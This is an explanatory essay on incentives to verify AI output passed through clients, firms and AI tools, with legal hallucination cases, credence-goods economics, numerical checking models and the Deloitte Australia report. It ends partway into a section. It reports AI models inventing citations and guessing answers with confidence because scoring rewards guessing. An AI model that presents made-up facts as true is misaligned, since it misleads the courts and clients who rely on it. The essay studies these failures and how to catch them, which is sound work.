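# Incentives to check AI output in chains of clients, intermediaries and AI systems

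## How AI work reaches a client who cannot inspect it

Clients hire lawyers, consultants and contractors for work they cannot do themselves and usually cannot judge either. These professionals now pass much of it to AI systems, mostly large language models, which are programs trained on very large bodies of text to write text on request. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, law students who work at a firm for the summer, said they used AI on the job, up from 80% a year earlier. A delegation chain links the client to the AI system. It is a series of parties, each doing work for the one above and passing some of it to the one below. The shortest chain has a client, who pays for the work and relies on it, an intermediary, who accepts the job, and an AI system, which drafts some or all of what the client receives.

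Many chains are longer. In a law firm, a partner gives a research question to an associate, who puts it to an AI tool, and the answer passes back through the associate and then the partner. A government department may hire a consultancy, as an Australian department hired Deloitte, which delivered a report with invented references in 2025. The consultancy may in turn hire a subcontractor whose staff use AI. The intermediary can also be software. An AI agent (an AI system that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision) can split a job among other agents, so that several links in a row contain no person.

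Sometimes AI output enters the chain without anyone deciding to use AI. In 2026 a senior crown prosecutor cited a nonexistent precedent to the High Court in London. The Guardian understood that the reference came from an AI response that appeared during an ordinary internet search, according to its story quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026).

### Why AI output needs checking

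That invented precedent is an example of hallucination, which is false content that an AI system presents as fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a more everyday example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked a leading open-source model for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, in July, June and January, but the true date is in autumn.

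Kalai and colleagues compare the model to a student in an exam. A blank answer scores nothing and a guess may score a point, so guessing raises the expected score. Most of the tests developers use to rate their models award points in the same way. Part of the problem starts earlier, in the training text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work one out from other facts. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model that has completed only its first stage of training to hallucinate on at least a fifth of them.

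Wrong answers of this kind are worded as confidently as right ones. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York case that made the problem famous in 2023, two lawyers filed a brief citing at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up, with quotations and internal citations. The researcher Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, listed 1,455 rulings on such material in mid-May 2026, and Hicks reports that the number had passed 2,000 by November. This count does not show how often paid professional work contains the same errors, because most of the rulings involve people representing themselves, and courts publish their rulings while consultancies keep most of their reports private.

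Software that looks up real documents before it answers can still hallucinate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, who found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in leading legal research products that work this way.

### Four grades of checking

Checking, or verification, means comparing AI output with a source or test independent of the AI before relying on it or delivering it. Rereading a draft and finding it convincing does not count, and neither does asking the AI again. When the court and opposing counsel in *Mata* questioned the cases, the lawyers produced copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a similar mistake by a lawyer whom a judge fined $1,000 in May 2026. After a law clerk caught fabricated quotations in the first draft,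 the lawyer asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. Seven quotations in the filed brief either misrepresented earlier rulings or did not appear in them.

Checks also vary widely in what they can catch. The simplest is whether a cited case, article or dataset exists. Anyone with access to the right database can check this quickly, and so can a program. Charlotin has built an automated reference checker, and Free Law Project, where Hicks writes, offers free tools for comparing AI work with court records.

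A support check tests whether the source says what the draft claims, so someone has to open the source and read it. *GANDR* (2026), which describes a system for drafting legal answers with a check on each claim, defines the lawyer's task as asking whether the source states the rule and supports the argument. A draft can pass an existence check and still fail a support check, as happened in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, recounts how the defendants told the court that the other side's brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The other side's counsel admitted the next day that they had revised the brief with an AI tool without verifying the citations, and filed a corrected version. The correction removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

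Some formal rules require checking only that authorities exist and support what they are cited for. UNC Law Library quotes a new court rule under which filers must verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited." A brief can satisfy that rule and still apply the right precedent to the wrong facts, or overlook a stronger one. Hicks places such errors, arguments that quietly hurt the client, at the opposite end of the range from fake cases. Finding them requires checking the reasoning, which takes roughly as much skill as writing the argument.

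The last check is a conclusion check, which tests whether the answer is right. In some fields this is the easiest check. A programmer, for example, can run the code against a set of tests. For a legal strategy or a forecast of a policy's cost, an expert may have to redo the work from scratch, or everyone may have to wait for the outcome.

The result of one check is weak evidence about the others. The judge who fined the lawyer over the seven quotations still granted part of the motion, so a lawyer can cite false support for a request the law allows. Conversely, a firm that tells its client "we checked the citations" may be telling the truth, but the statement may cover only the part of the job that needed no expert.

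### Credence goods and moral hazard

The client is in a poor position to notice the difference. A shopper can judge clothes by looking at them before buying, and wine by drinking it (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011, *The Economics of Credence Goods*). But buyers cannot judge the quality of some services even after receiving them. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) named these credence goods, because the buyer has to take them on trust. *Expert Costs and the Role of Verifiability* (Li, Ouyang and Zhang, 2022) gives the example of a car with a leaking water tank. The mechanic replaces the pump and the car runs well, but the owner never finds out whether a new connection, a much smaller repair, would have been enough.

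Professional advice can be harder to judge than that repair. The car owner knows that the leak has stopped. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) treats this as the typical case, in which customers can see that the service was sufficient but not whether it was necessary. A client often cannot tell whether a legal memo or a policy report is even sufficient. A memo that rests on a misread case looks sound until somebody relies on it.

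Li and colleagues list three ways an expert can cheat in such a market: selling more treatment than the problem needs, selling too little to solve it, or charging for treatment that never took place. Selling unchecked AI work at the price of expert work is the third kind of cheating even when the draft is right, because the client has paid for care that nobody took. If the draft is wrong, the client has also received too little to solve the problem.

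Moral hazard is the temptation to take less care when others cannot see the care taken and bear part of the loss. Finding out why a car will not start takes effort that the customer cannot observe, so *Experts vs. discounters* (2009), by Dulleck and Kerschbamer, treats honest diagnosis as a moral hazard problem. A mechanic could skip the tests, guess that the battery is at fault and let the customer pay for the guess. A consultant who only glances at an AI draft before forwarding it to a client is doing much the same thing.

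Professions have long had defences against this. In *The dark side of AI in professional services*, Trincado-Munoz, Cordasco and Vorley (2024) argue that formal and informal rules, above all fiduciary duty (the obligation to act in the client's interest), keep trust between clients and professionals intact, and that a disorderly adoption of AI could undermine that trust. Their argument is conceptual and includes no measurements, but other work has measured how AI has changed the costs on each side.

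### Cheap drafts, slow checks

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on work tasks from 44 occupations. On a subset of 220 tasks, a human expert needed 404 minutes on average, at a wage cost of $361. OpenAI's GPT-5 was about 90 times faster, taking less than five minutes. An expert needed 109 minutes, at a cost of $86, to assess a finished piece of work.

Most of the saving disappears once somebody does that assessment. Graders preferred GPT-5's work to the human expert's in 39% of comparisons. Suppose a professional reviews every draft and does the task by hand in the other 61% of cases. The expected time is then about 360 minutes, made up of 5 for the draft, 109 for the review and 246 for the redoing (61% of the 404 minutes needed to do the task by hand). This is 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. If the professional instead keeps asking for new drafts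 until one is good enough, the work is 1.39 times as fast.

Work from models better than GPT-5, which dates from 2025, needs less redoing but still takes as long to review. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates from the same numbers that review time alone caps the speedup at 3.6 times, however good the drafts become. The 109-minute review time may be high for routine practice, since it comes from graders who were comparing rival pieces of work on a task they had not graded before. Patwardhan and colleagues also left out the time supervisors spend reviewing human work, which makes unaided experts look faster. Even so, the difference between a 90-fold and a 3.6-fold speedup is large, and an intermediary who skips the review gains all of it.

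Lijo gives a small example of this in an office. Two analysts get the same AI draft of a one-page brief with figures from three companies' filings, which would take ninety minutes to write by hand. One checks the draft against the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six minutes. The first analyst spent the extra 28 minutes on a support check, which is one of the less time-consuming kinds of check.

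In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build a general theory on this imbalance. In their model, the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, while human time and experience limit how far the cost of verifying it can fall. They point out that AI first spread in uses where a person can check the output in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code. As AI takes on longer tasks, they expect a growing range of cases in which deploying unverified work is "privately rational", meaning that it benefits the firm while others bear the risk. This is a theoretical prediction, but Murray notes in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, an article on the paper, that companies already produce more code than anyone can realistically audit and often ship it anyway. The theory fits reasoning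 checks better than existence checks, because software has also lowered the cost of existence checks.

AI has also spoiled a rough test of quality that clients used to have. Careful, specific prose took effort, so it was some evidence that the writer had put effort into the rest of the work. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured this on Freelancer.com, a site where employers hire people for one-off coding jobs. Before language models, tailoring a proposal one standard deviation more closely to the job raised an applicant's chance of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, on a site where bids ran from $30 to $250. Tailored proposals also predicted successful work. After language models spread, they no longer did, and employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply.

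*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar break in scientific papers. More complex writing was associated with a better chance of publication among manuscripts written without AI, but with lower assessments from other scientists among AI-assisted ones. Neither study looked at consultancy reports or legal briefs, but clients of consultancies and law firms have also relied on polished writing as a sign of quality, and AI produces it just as easily there.

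### Why would nobody check?

Checking reasoning and conclusions takes an expert, which is what the client has hired. The intermediary also has alternatives when checking takes too much work. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) lists several for lawyers: decline the task, do it without the tool, use the tool only on the parts that someone can verify, redo the work in full, or verify what they can and accept responsibility for the rest. The only option their professional duties rule out is relying on the output with no verification or review. So why would a firm that sells its expertise deliver work that nobody checked?

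A firm may skip checking AI output because checking takes hours that the client cannot see. If errors seldom come to light, or cost the firm little when they do, the firm comes out ahead by not checking. Or everyone in the chain may rely on someone else. The partner may assume that the associate has read the cases, while the associate expects the partner to catch anything serious. People may also trust the tool too much. *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes how nonexistent authorities turned up in eight court filings by outside lawyers for the insurer State Farm. The lawyer responsible said she had believed that the AI platform was connected to the firm's subscription to Westlaw, a legal database, and checked citations itself, but the platform did not check them.

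More than one of these reasons can apply to the same firm at once, but they need different remedies. A bigger fine gives a firm that skips checks to save money more reason to do them, but it may have little effect on a lawyer who sincerely thinks the software has already done the checking.

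## When checking pays for the intermediary

Suppose an intermediary cares only about money, knows how often its AI tool makes mistakes, and can skip the checks without the client noticing. Checking costs it staff time. In return it gets protection from a penalty, which it would pay only if the delivered work contained an error and somebody found it. So it gains by checking if

*exposure probability × fall in the chance of a faulty delivery × private penalty > cost of checking*

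The exposure probability is the chance that someone finds an error in delivered work and traces it to the intermediary. The private penalty is what the intermediary then loses in refunds, fines, costs and future business. The middle term is the chance of delivering faulty work without a check, minus the chance with one.

The client's condition is different. Bad advice hurts the client whether or not anybody traces the error, so the exposure probability drops out and the client's own harm takes the place of the penalty:

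*fall in the chance of a faulty delivery × full harm to the client > cost of checking*

Suppose a faulty report would cost the client $20,000 on average and have a one-in-ten chance of costing the consultancy $60,000. A check certain to prevent the fault is then worth $20,000 to the client but only $6,000 to the consultancy. An intermediary can also gain more from checking than its client does. A court that fines lawyers heavily for harmless slips gives them a reason to check more than their clients would want to pay for.

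### A hypothetical report with 200 citations

Suppose a consultancy uses an AI to draft a report with 200 citations. Checking costs $15 per citation, or $3,000 for all of them, and catches 95% of the wrong ones. If anyone exposes an error, the firm loses $60,000, no matter how many errors there are. Each citation is right or wrong independently of the others.

If the AI gets 2% of citations wrong, the chance that all 200 are right is 0.98^200, or just under 2%, so an unchecked report is faulty 98% of the time. The check cuts the error rate to 0.1% per citation and the chance of a faulty report to 18%. That drop of 80 percentage points times $60,000 is about $48,000, so the $3,000 check pays once the exposure probability is above 6%.

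Now the firm switches to a better AI that makes a tenth as many errors.

| | AI wrong on 2% of citations | AI wrong on 0.2% of citations |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a faulty report, unchecked | 98% | 33% |
| Chance of a faulty report, checked | 18% | 2% |
| Checking pays above an exposure probability of | 6% | 16% |
| Expected saving from checking, at 10% exposure | $4,800 | $1,900 |
| Client's risk of a faulty report, at 10% exposure | 18% (firm checks) | 33% (firm does not check) |

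With exposure at 10%, the firm stops checking when it uses the better AI, and the client's risk of a faulty report rises from 18% to 33%. If a faulty report costs the client $20,000 on average, the client would still want the check, because checking the better AI's draft is worth about $6,200, twice the price of the check. The firm would check again only if the penalty rose from $60,000 to about $97,000.

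As the AI's error rate falls from 2% to 0.4% of citations, the firm keeps checking and the client's risk falls to about 4%. Around that point, checking starts to cost the firm more than it saves, so the firm stops and the client's risk jumps to about 54%. The risk falls again as the AI improves further, but it does not get back below 18% until the AI gets fewer than one citation in a thousand wrong.

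The firm does better to check all the citations or none than to check half. With the worse AI, checking half costs $1,500, but the 100 unchecked citations usually contain an error too. The chance of a faulty report therefore falls only from 98% to 88%, which saves the firm about $600.

Some of these numbers assume a flat 10% chance of exposure, which may be unrealistic because errors are easier to catch in a report with four wrong citations than in a report with one. If each wrong citation instead has its own 10% chance of discovery, the check saves the firm about $18,600 with the worse AI and $2,200 with the better one, and the firm still stops checking when it upgrades.

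The 95% catch rate is probably too high for the better AI. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), an analysis of human review of high-stakes AI output, points out that inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often, so verifying highly accurate output can cost more. If the catch rate fell to 70% because the checker had seen so many correct citations in a row, the better AI's threshold would rise from 16% to 23%.

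The cost of checking matters just as much. Software that only looked up whether each source exists might cost $1 per citation. If it caught the same share of errors, checking the better AI's draft would pay above an exposure probability of about 1%. But checking whether a source supports the claim still takes a skilled reader. In the model of Catalini and colleagues, the cost of verification rises with expert wages and with the time results take to come in, so some checks become uneconomic even though they are technically possible.

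### Paying someone to stay alert

An employer who pays a person to oversee an AI faces the same calculation. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on this problem, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. As the AI improves, the employer must pay more to keep the reviewer vigilant, because the reviewer's effort goes into output that is almost always right. A rational employer may therefore delay adopting the better AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. In the citation example, with exposure at 10%, the client would be right to prefer the less reliable AI.

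In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general version. In their model, a worker receives an AI's answer and can either submit it unchanged or check it for mistakes. If the employer pays a bonus for each correct answer, checking can earn the worker more only when the AI is wrong. If the AI is wrong one time in 500 instead of one time in 50, the same effort earns the extra bonus a tenth as often, so the bonus has to be ten times as large to give the worker the same incentive to check.

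Random spot checks have the same problem, because they also reward the worker for accuracy, which the AI mostly supplies. So do more elaborate bonus schemes. Yin and colleagues show that under any rule based only on accuracy, the required pay grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero, though the minimum they can prove grows more slowly for complicated rules than for a simple bonus. Their solution is to plant errors, so that the reward for alertness no longer depends on how often the AI fails.

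Both results are theoretical and concern an employer who can find out whether answers are right. A client who has hired an expert often cannot, which makes the expert's incentive to check even weaker.

### When the worker can also refuse to use AI

The consultancy in the citation example had already decided to use AI. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who makes that decision too. The worker chooses a probability of handing the task to AI and how much effort to put into checking the result. If they find an error, they redo the task by hand. So the task can succeed in three ways: the worker does it correctly, the AI does it correctly, or the worker catches and corrects the AI's error.

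The worker gains from success, loses from failure and bears the burden of the effort. The institution, which could be an employer or a client, gains more from success and loses more from failure, but bears only a fraction of that burden. It judges the worker by results and does not see how the worker got them.

For the worker, the value of a given amount of checking is

*AI's error rate × chance that the check finds the error × (value of redoing the task − cost of redoing it) − effort of checking*

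This is close to the condition for the consultancy, except that it includes the work of fixing any errors found. It also depends on the AI's error rate, so a better AI lowers the return on checking here as well.

The worker's payoff changes linearly with the probability of using AI, so the best choice is either always to use it or never to use it. That leaves three options, which are manual work, AI with checking, and AI without checking. Which is best depends on how efficiently the worker does the task by hand and how well the worker spots the AI's errors. A tiny difference in either ability can move a worker from one option to another.

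Huang and colleagues give an example in which the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The worker gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure. The institution gains 14 or loses 12, and it also subtracts 30% of the worker's effort from its own payoff. For a worker of moderate efficiency, the task takes 2.5 in effort. Doing it by hand gives the worker a payoff of 2.0 and the institution 6.75. If the worker hands the task to AI without checking the output, the worker gets 3.1 and the institution 4.9.

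This worker knows that the AI is less accurate and uses it anyway. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) explains that people gain by deferring to AI whenever their advantage in accuracy is smaller than the effort of doing the task divided by what is at stake for them. Here the effort is 2.5 and the stake is 14 (the 8 gained from success plus the 6 lost from failure), so the threshold is about 18 percentage points, and the worker's advantage is only 10. A more efficient worker, for whom the effort is only 1, would have a threshold of about 7 points and would do the task by hand.

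The outcome also depends heavily on skill at checking, which the example measures from 0 to 1. The worker of middling efficiency checks nothing if this skill is below about 0.18. Between 0.18 and about 0.37, the worker checks, but too little, and the institution is still worse off than before AI. With a skill of 1, both sides gain, and the worker gets about 4.0 and the institution about 8.5.

The more efficient worker switches suddenly at a checking skill of 0.35. Just below that level, the worker does everything by hand, and the institution gets 7.2. Just above it, the worker gives everything to AI and checks it with about three quarters of the maximum effort, so a slight improvement in checking skill reduces what the institution gets to 7.0.

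A better AI can leave the institution worse off. If the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, an efficient worker who is poor at checking stops working by hand and delivers the AI's output unchecked. The institution's payoff falls from 7.2 to 6.2 because the chance of success drops from 75% to 70%.

### What the institution can do about it

Huang and colleagues use the same example to test several remedies. Training helps, and improving a worker's checking is usually a cheaper way to bring them up to standard than making them more efficient at the task, if a unit of either ability costs the same.

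Raising the worker's reward for success has mixed effects. If the institution transfers 1 unit of its own benefit from success to a worker of middling efficiency with a checking skill of 0.1, the worker still checks nothing, and the institution's payoff drops from 4.9 to 4.25. The same transfer makes checking worthwhile for other workers. The results look more favourable when Huang and colleagues let the institution choose the best transfer for each worker, but partly because they also credit the institution with an additional benefit that grows with the transfer.

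Paying for the checking itself works more reliably. A reward equal to a fifth of the cost of each unit of checking effort lowers the skill at which the middling worker starts to check from about 0.18 to 0.14. It also shrinks the range of workers whose value falls when they get access to AI, although the benefit still varies among workers. But the institution has to observe the checking, which a client usually cannot do.

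The model covers one worker and one task, and it treats skill at checking as fixed, so it leaves out learning and the loss of skill through disuse. The basic version also assumes that the worker knows how accurate the AI is. Huang and colleagues relax this assumption and find that workers who believe the AI succeeds 70% of the time, when the true rate is 65%, hand over more work and do more harm. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), such misjudgements help determine whether a better AI improves the joint result. That paper also describes work by de Véricourt and Gurkan, who show that people supervising a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are. Tight deadlines can have a similar effect to overconfidence in the AI, since a worker without time to do the task by hand may have no real alternative to using AI output unchecked.

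Huang and colleagues show how to fit the model to data from one clinician reading X-rays, but they do not test it against behaviour. Over 38 cases, the clinician's diagnoses matched the experts' 44.7% of the time without the AI's help and 39.5% with it. The AI's own diagnoses matched 36.8% of the time.

For a client who relies on hired experts, the most important assumption is that the worker always loses something when a task fails. Suppose only one failure in ten is discovered, and the worker collects the reward for success the other nine times. The expected difference to the worker between success and failure then falls from 14 to 1.4. For the worker of medium efficiency, redoing a failed task would take effort worth 2.5 and bring in about 1, so this worker would rather not find the errors. Even with the best checking skill in the example, the worker would check only if more than 37% of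 failures were discovered.

### Who pays for an hour of checking?

So far the intermediary has paid for the checks itself, as it does under a fixed fee. The client pays the same amount whatever the firm does, so a firm that skips the $3,000 check keeps the $3,000. A flat retainer, which pays for access to advice over a period, has the same effect.

When a firm bills by the hour, the client pays for the checking. The American Bar Association's 2024 ethics opinion on generative AI, summarised in LawNext's *In First Ethics Ruling on Gen AI* (2024), gives the example of a lawyer who spends 15 minutes entering information into an AI tool to draft a pleading. The lawyer may charge for those 15 minutes and for the time spent reviewing the draft. If the client accepts the bill, the check costs the firm nothing, and any chance of exposure is reason enough to do it.

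That holds only if the firm actually worked the hours it bills. A client who cannot see whether a check took place also cannot see how long it took. A dishonest firm can send a false invoice for 15 hours of checking, do none of it and use the time for another client, so it is tempted to skip the check just as it would be under a fixed fee.

AI is also making hourly billing harder to sustain. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos (2026) argue in *Pricing Consulting Services in the Age of Agentic AI* that a consultancy's reported hours used to be a fair guide to its effort, but that the same slides may now come from a team working for weeks or from one consultant working for a few hours with AI. They expect consultancies to move towards a fixed base fee with a bonus for results. (Conversations with Accenture executives helped inspire their framework, and Accenture has given money to Brynjolfsson's research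 centre at Stanford.) If they are right, clients will more often pay fees that don't rise with the hours worked, so each hour of checking will come out of the firm's profit.

Some evidence also favours fixed fees. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos cite research on software outsourcing by Gopal and Koka, who argue that a fixed price makes suppliers work harder and deliver better quality because they bear the expense of redoing bad work. But a client can run software and send it back if it fails. In Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos's analysis, a fixed fee works well when the finished product is good evidence of the effort behind it, which a legal memo or a policy report seldom is.

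Professional bodies have focused on the size of the fee. According to LawNext, the American Bar Association's opinion warns that it may be unreasonable to charge the same fixed fee for work done with AI as without it. The Virginia State Bar's *Legal Ethics Opinion 1901* (2025), which the state's Supreme Court approved, is more permissive. As the Oklahoma Bar Association's *Value Over Hours* explains, it does not require lawyers to lower a flat fee simply because AI made the work faster. Neither position gives lawyers much more reason to check the AI's output. A lawyer who cuts a fixed fee by $5,000 loses that money with or without the check, and skipping the check still saves $3,000.

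Under a success fee, the intermediary again pays for the checking, but it also gains if the project succeeds. For the consultancy with the better AI and a 10% exposure probability, the $3,000 check saves only $1,900. If an error in the report would lower the project's chance of success by 20 percentage points, the check raises that chance by about 6 points, because it makes a faulty report 31 points less likely. A success fee of roughly $18,400 would then cover the $1,100 shortfall. This incentive doesn't require anyone to trace the error to the firm, because the firm loses its fee whenever the project fails.

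Outcome-based pricing is attractive where it works, and clients are using it. McKinsey disclosed in November 2025 that roughly a quarter of its global fees came from such pricing, according to Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos. They also point out that although software can measure results ever more precisely, this does not separate the consultant's contribution from market conditions or the client's own efforts. A success fee therefore suits a fraud-detection system better than a corporate strategy. It can also reward faulty work, because faulty work sometimes succeeds. The side that filed the brief with seven bad quotations still won part of what it asked for.

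### Is reputation enough?

One objection is that firms depend on their reputations, and no sensible firm would risk a good client to save $3,000. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos mention reputation and repeated dealings, but treat them as affecting how much consultants earn, not which kind of fee suits the job. For checking, future business can be the largest part of the penalty. Suppose the $60,000 penalty consists of $20,000 in refunds and costs and $40,000 in profit from a client who would leave. With the better AI and a 10% exposure probability, the firm needs a total penalty of about $97,000 before it will check. It reaches that total if the client's future business is worth $77,000, and many long relationships are worth more.

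Publicity can make an error much more costly still. If an exposed error would drive away several clients and cost the firm $1 million, checking the better AI's draft pays whenever the chance of exposure is above 1%. The objection is often right for large firms doing work that other people will read closely.

But reputation is part of the penalty, and the firm still multiplies the penalty by the chance of exposure. If only one faulty report in 200 is ever exposed, even a loss of $1 million justifies spending only about $1,550 on the check. Reputation therefore gives the least protection in work where clients never discover the errors. It also does little for a client who will hire the firm only once, or when the adviser is about to retire. And if clients who hear of a scandal come to distrust every firm in the field, the careless firm bears only part of the damage. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification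 Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) describes a similar problem, a prisoner's dilemma in which people's individually sensible reliance on AI lowers the standards they all share.

The American legal market offers indirect evidence about which firms have the most to lose. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) found that firms with lower revenue per lawyer report stronger AI integration. The largest firms reported 13% revenue growth in 2025 while their billable hours barely rose, so they earned more per billable hour. If revenue per lawyer roughly tracks the value of a firm's reputation, then AI is most integrated in the firms whose reputations give them the least incentive to be careful.

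That inference is tentative because Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether anyone checked the AI's work. They also offer another explanation for the pattern. Clients may be more likely to forbid their lawyers to use AI when a lot of money is at stake, which is also when they tend to hire expensive firms.

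## Why clients cannot tell checked work from unchecked work

Clients would often pay for a check if they could tell it had been done. For the consultancy with the better AI in the citation example, the check costs $3,000 and is worth about $6,200 to the client. But a client who cannot tell a checked report from an unchecked one has to offer the same price for both. If the client believes that half of all firms check, it will add at most $3,100 to its offer, and firms that skip the check will collect that $3,100 too. With a 10% probability of exposure, a firm gains $1,100 by no longer checking. As more firms stop, clients offer less, until all the work is unchecked and priced accordingly.

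George Akerlof described this process in 1970 in *The Market for "Lemons"*. Buyers who cannot spot a bad used car offer a price based on average quality, so the owners of good cars stop selling. The buyer of a bad car learns the truth when it breaks down, but a client who never learns whether the advice was sound does not know to avoid the same firm next time.

### When experts sell honestly

Markets for expert services do not always collapse this way. In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) worked out when an expert who knows more than the customer will still sell the right service. Suppose a car has either a minor fault, which costs the garage $20 to fix, or a major one, which costs it $60. The major repair also fixes a minor fault, and only the garage knows which fault the car has.

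The garage will do the right repair if three conditions hold. First, it must be unable to tell beforehand which customers are more likely to have a major fault or which value a working car more. Second, customers must go through with the repair after the diagnosis instead of taking the car elsewhere. Third, either customers must be able to see which repair they got, which economists call verifiability, or the garage must be obliged to fix the fault whatever it costs, which they call liability.

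Verifiability works through prices. If the minor repair costs the garage $20 and the major one $60, charging $50 and $90 earns it $30 on either repair, so it has no reason to lie about the fault. Under liability, it can charge everyone $70. It then does the minor repair whenever that is enough, because it costs less, and the major repair otherwise. With neither safeguard, the garage does the minor repair on every car and bills for the major one. Customers who expect this pay less or stay away.

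An unchecked AI draft is like the minor repair. It is sometimes all the client needs, and the firm can charge for the more expensive checked version whether or not it did the check. With verifiability, the client could see whether the firm had checked the draft. With liability, the firm would have to correct or compensate for any report that turned out to be wrong. But liability also depends on somebody noticing the failure, which the reader of a policy report may never do. Some consultancy clients also read more closely than others, and a firm that knows which ones do can check only their reports.

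Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter tested the theory in a laboratory with 936 participants, who traded as buyers and sellers for real money. The researchers varied whether sellers had to provide a sufficient treatment (liability), whether buyers could see which treatment they had received (verifiability), whether buyers could recognise a seller from earlier rounds (reputation), and whether sellers competed for buyers. The theory predicted that either liability or verifiability would be enough, but liability greatly improved the results and verifiability did little. Reputation also made little difference. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but it did not make the market more efficient unless sellers were liable.

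Kerschbamer, Sutter and Dulleck (2017) offer an explanation for why verifiability had so little effect in *How Social Preferences Shape Incentives in (Experimental) Markets for Credence Goods*. A seller who earns the same on both treatments has no financial reason to prefer either, so the seller's feelings about the buyer's earnings can determine the choice. Sellers varied in these feelings, and some preferred the wrong treatment. A consultant whose fee is the same with or without a check is in a similar position, except that the check also takes effort.

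These results favour making firms pay for errors over just letting clients watch. But the experiment enforced liability perfectly, because its rules prevented a liable seller from providing too little. Outside the laboratory, a client has to discover the error, prove it and ask for the money back.

In real markets, the person dealing with the expert is sometimes spending someone else's money, which can raise the bill. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) reviews the research since 2006. In one experiment from that period, Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2016) took computers with the same fault to repair shops in Austria. The average bill was about €70, but it rose by more than 80% when the customer mentioned that insurance would cover the cost, mainly because shops replaced more parts than necessary and billed for more working time. Officials who hire consultants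 also spend other people's money, and all the clients in the consultancy cases below were governments.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system for penalising welfare recipients who miss obligations such as job-search appointments. The department wanted independent assurance that the system worked as intended, so a careful check was a large part of what it was paying for.

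On 1 July 2025, three days before delivery, an official sent Deloitte a list of twelve problems with the draft's footnotes and layout, according to emails that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released. Nine were broken web links and three concerned page numbers. The official had evidently clicked the links, but the invented books and articles in the report had no links, so this check could not catch them.

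On 22 August, seven weeks after the date on Deloitte's final report, a journalist from the Australian Financial Review wrote to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations with a welfare academic's concerns about it. The report cited two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed, and a nonexistent article attributed to Carolyn Adams. It also gave a real article by Terry Carney a false title, and the academic believed that the article argued against the position Deloitte had cited it to support. The department forwarded the query to Deloitte and asked for an answer by the end of the day.

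Deloitte drafted a press statement that afternoon, telling reporters that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources" and that the content of each article was accurate. In a letter that evening, it assured the department that the errors affected only footnotes and the reference list. Neither message mentioned AI. The letter included a table of corrected references, and some of the corrections are hard to explain as formatting slips. Deloitte replaced Adams's supposed article, on lessons from the social security system for regulating behaviour, with one on the structure of the office that oversees privacy and freedom of information. It also replaced six citations to exact pages of a nonexistent Crawford book with citations to a single chapter of another book, without page numbers.

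Five days later the journalist found an error outside the footnotes. Deloitte had quoted a judge in *Amato v Commonwealth*, a leading case on "robodebt", the government's unlawful automated debt collection from welfare recipients. The quotation, supposedly from paragraphs 25 and 26, did not appear in the judge's order, which had no such paragraphs. Deloitte had also misspelled the judge's name and given the case number of an unrelated migration case.

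Deloitte explained what had happened in a letter of 2 September to the Department of Finance, which oversees government purchasing. The employment department had agreed to one use of AI, a tool based on ChatGPT for analysing computer code, after assessing a proposal that covered the risks. Near the end of the job, the team had also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's own AI system, for two "publishing related tasks". They gave the software their source list and draft citations and asked it to complete and format the citations. They also had it shorten a summary of the *Amato* case. Completing citations is riskier than it sounds, because language models tend to guess arbitrary facts such as a missing title or page number.

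Deloitte also said to the finance officials that it had told the employment department what caused the errors. The department disputed this on 8 September. Its deputy secretary, Tania Rishniw, wrote that Deloitte's staff had apologised at once but had "at no point" attributed the errors to generative AI. She asked Deloitte to correct its letter and return the last instalment of the fee, A$97,587.11. The payment depended on a report of professional quality, and Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI.

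### Did the findings stand?

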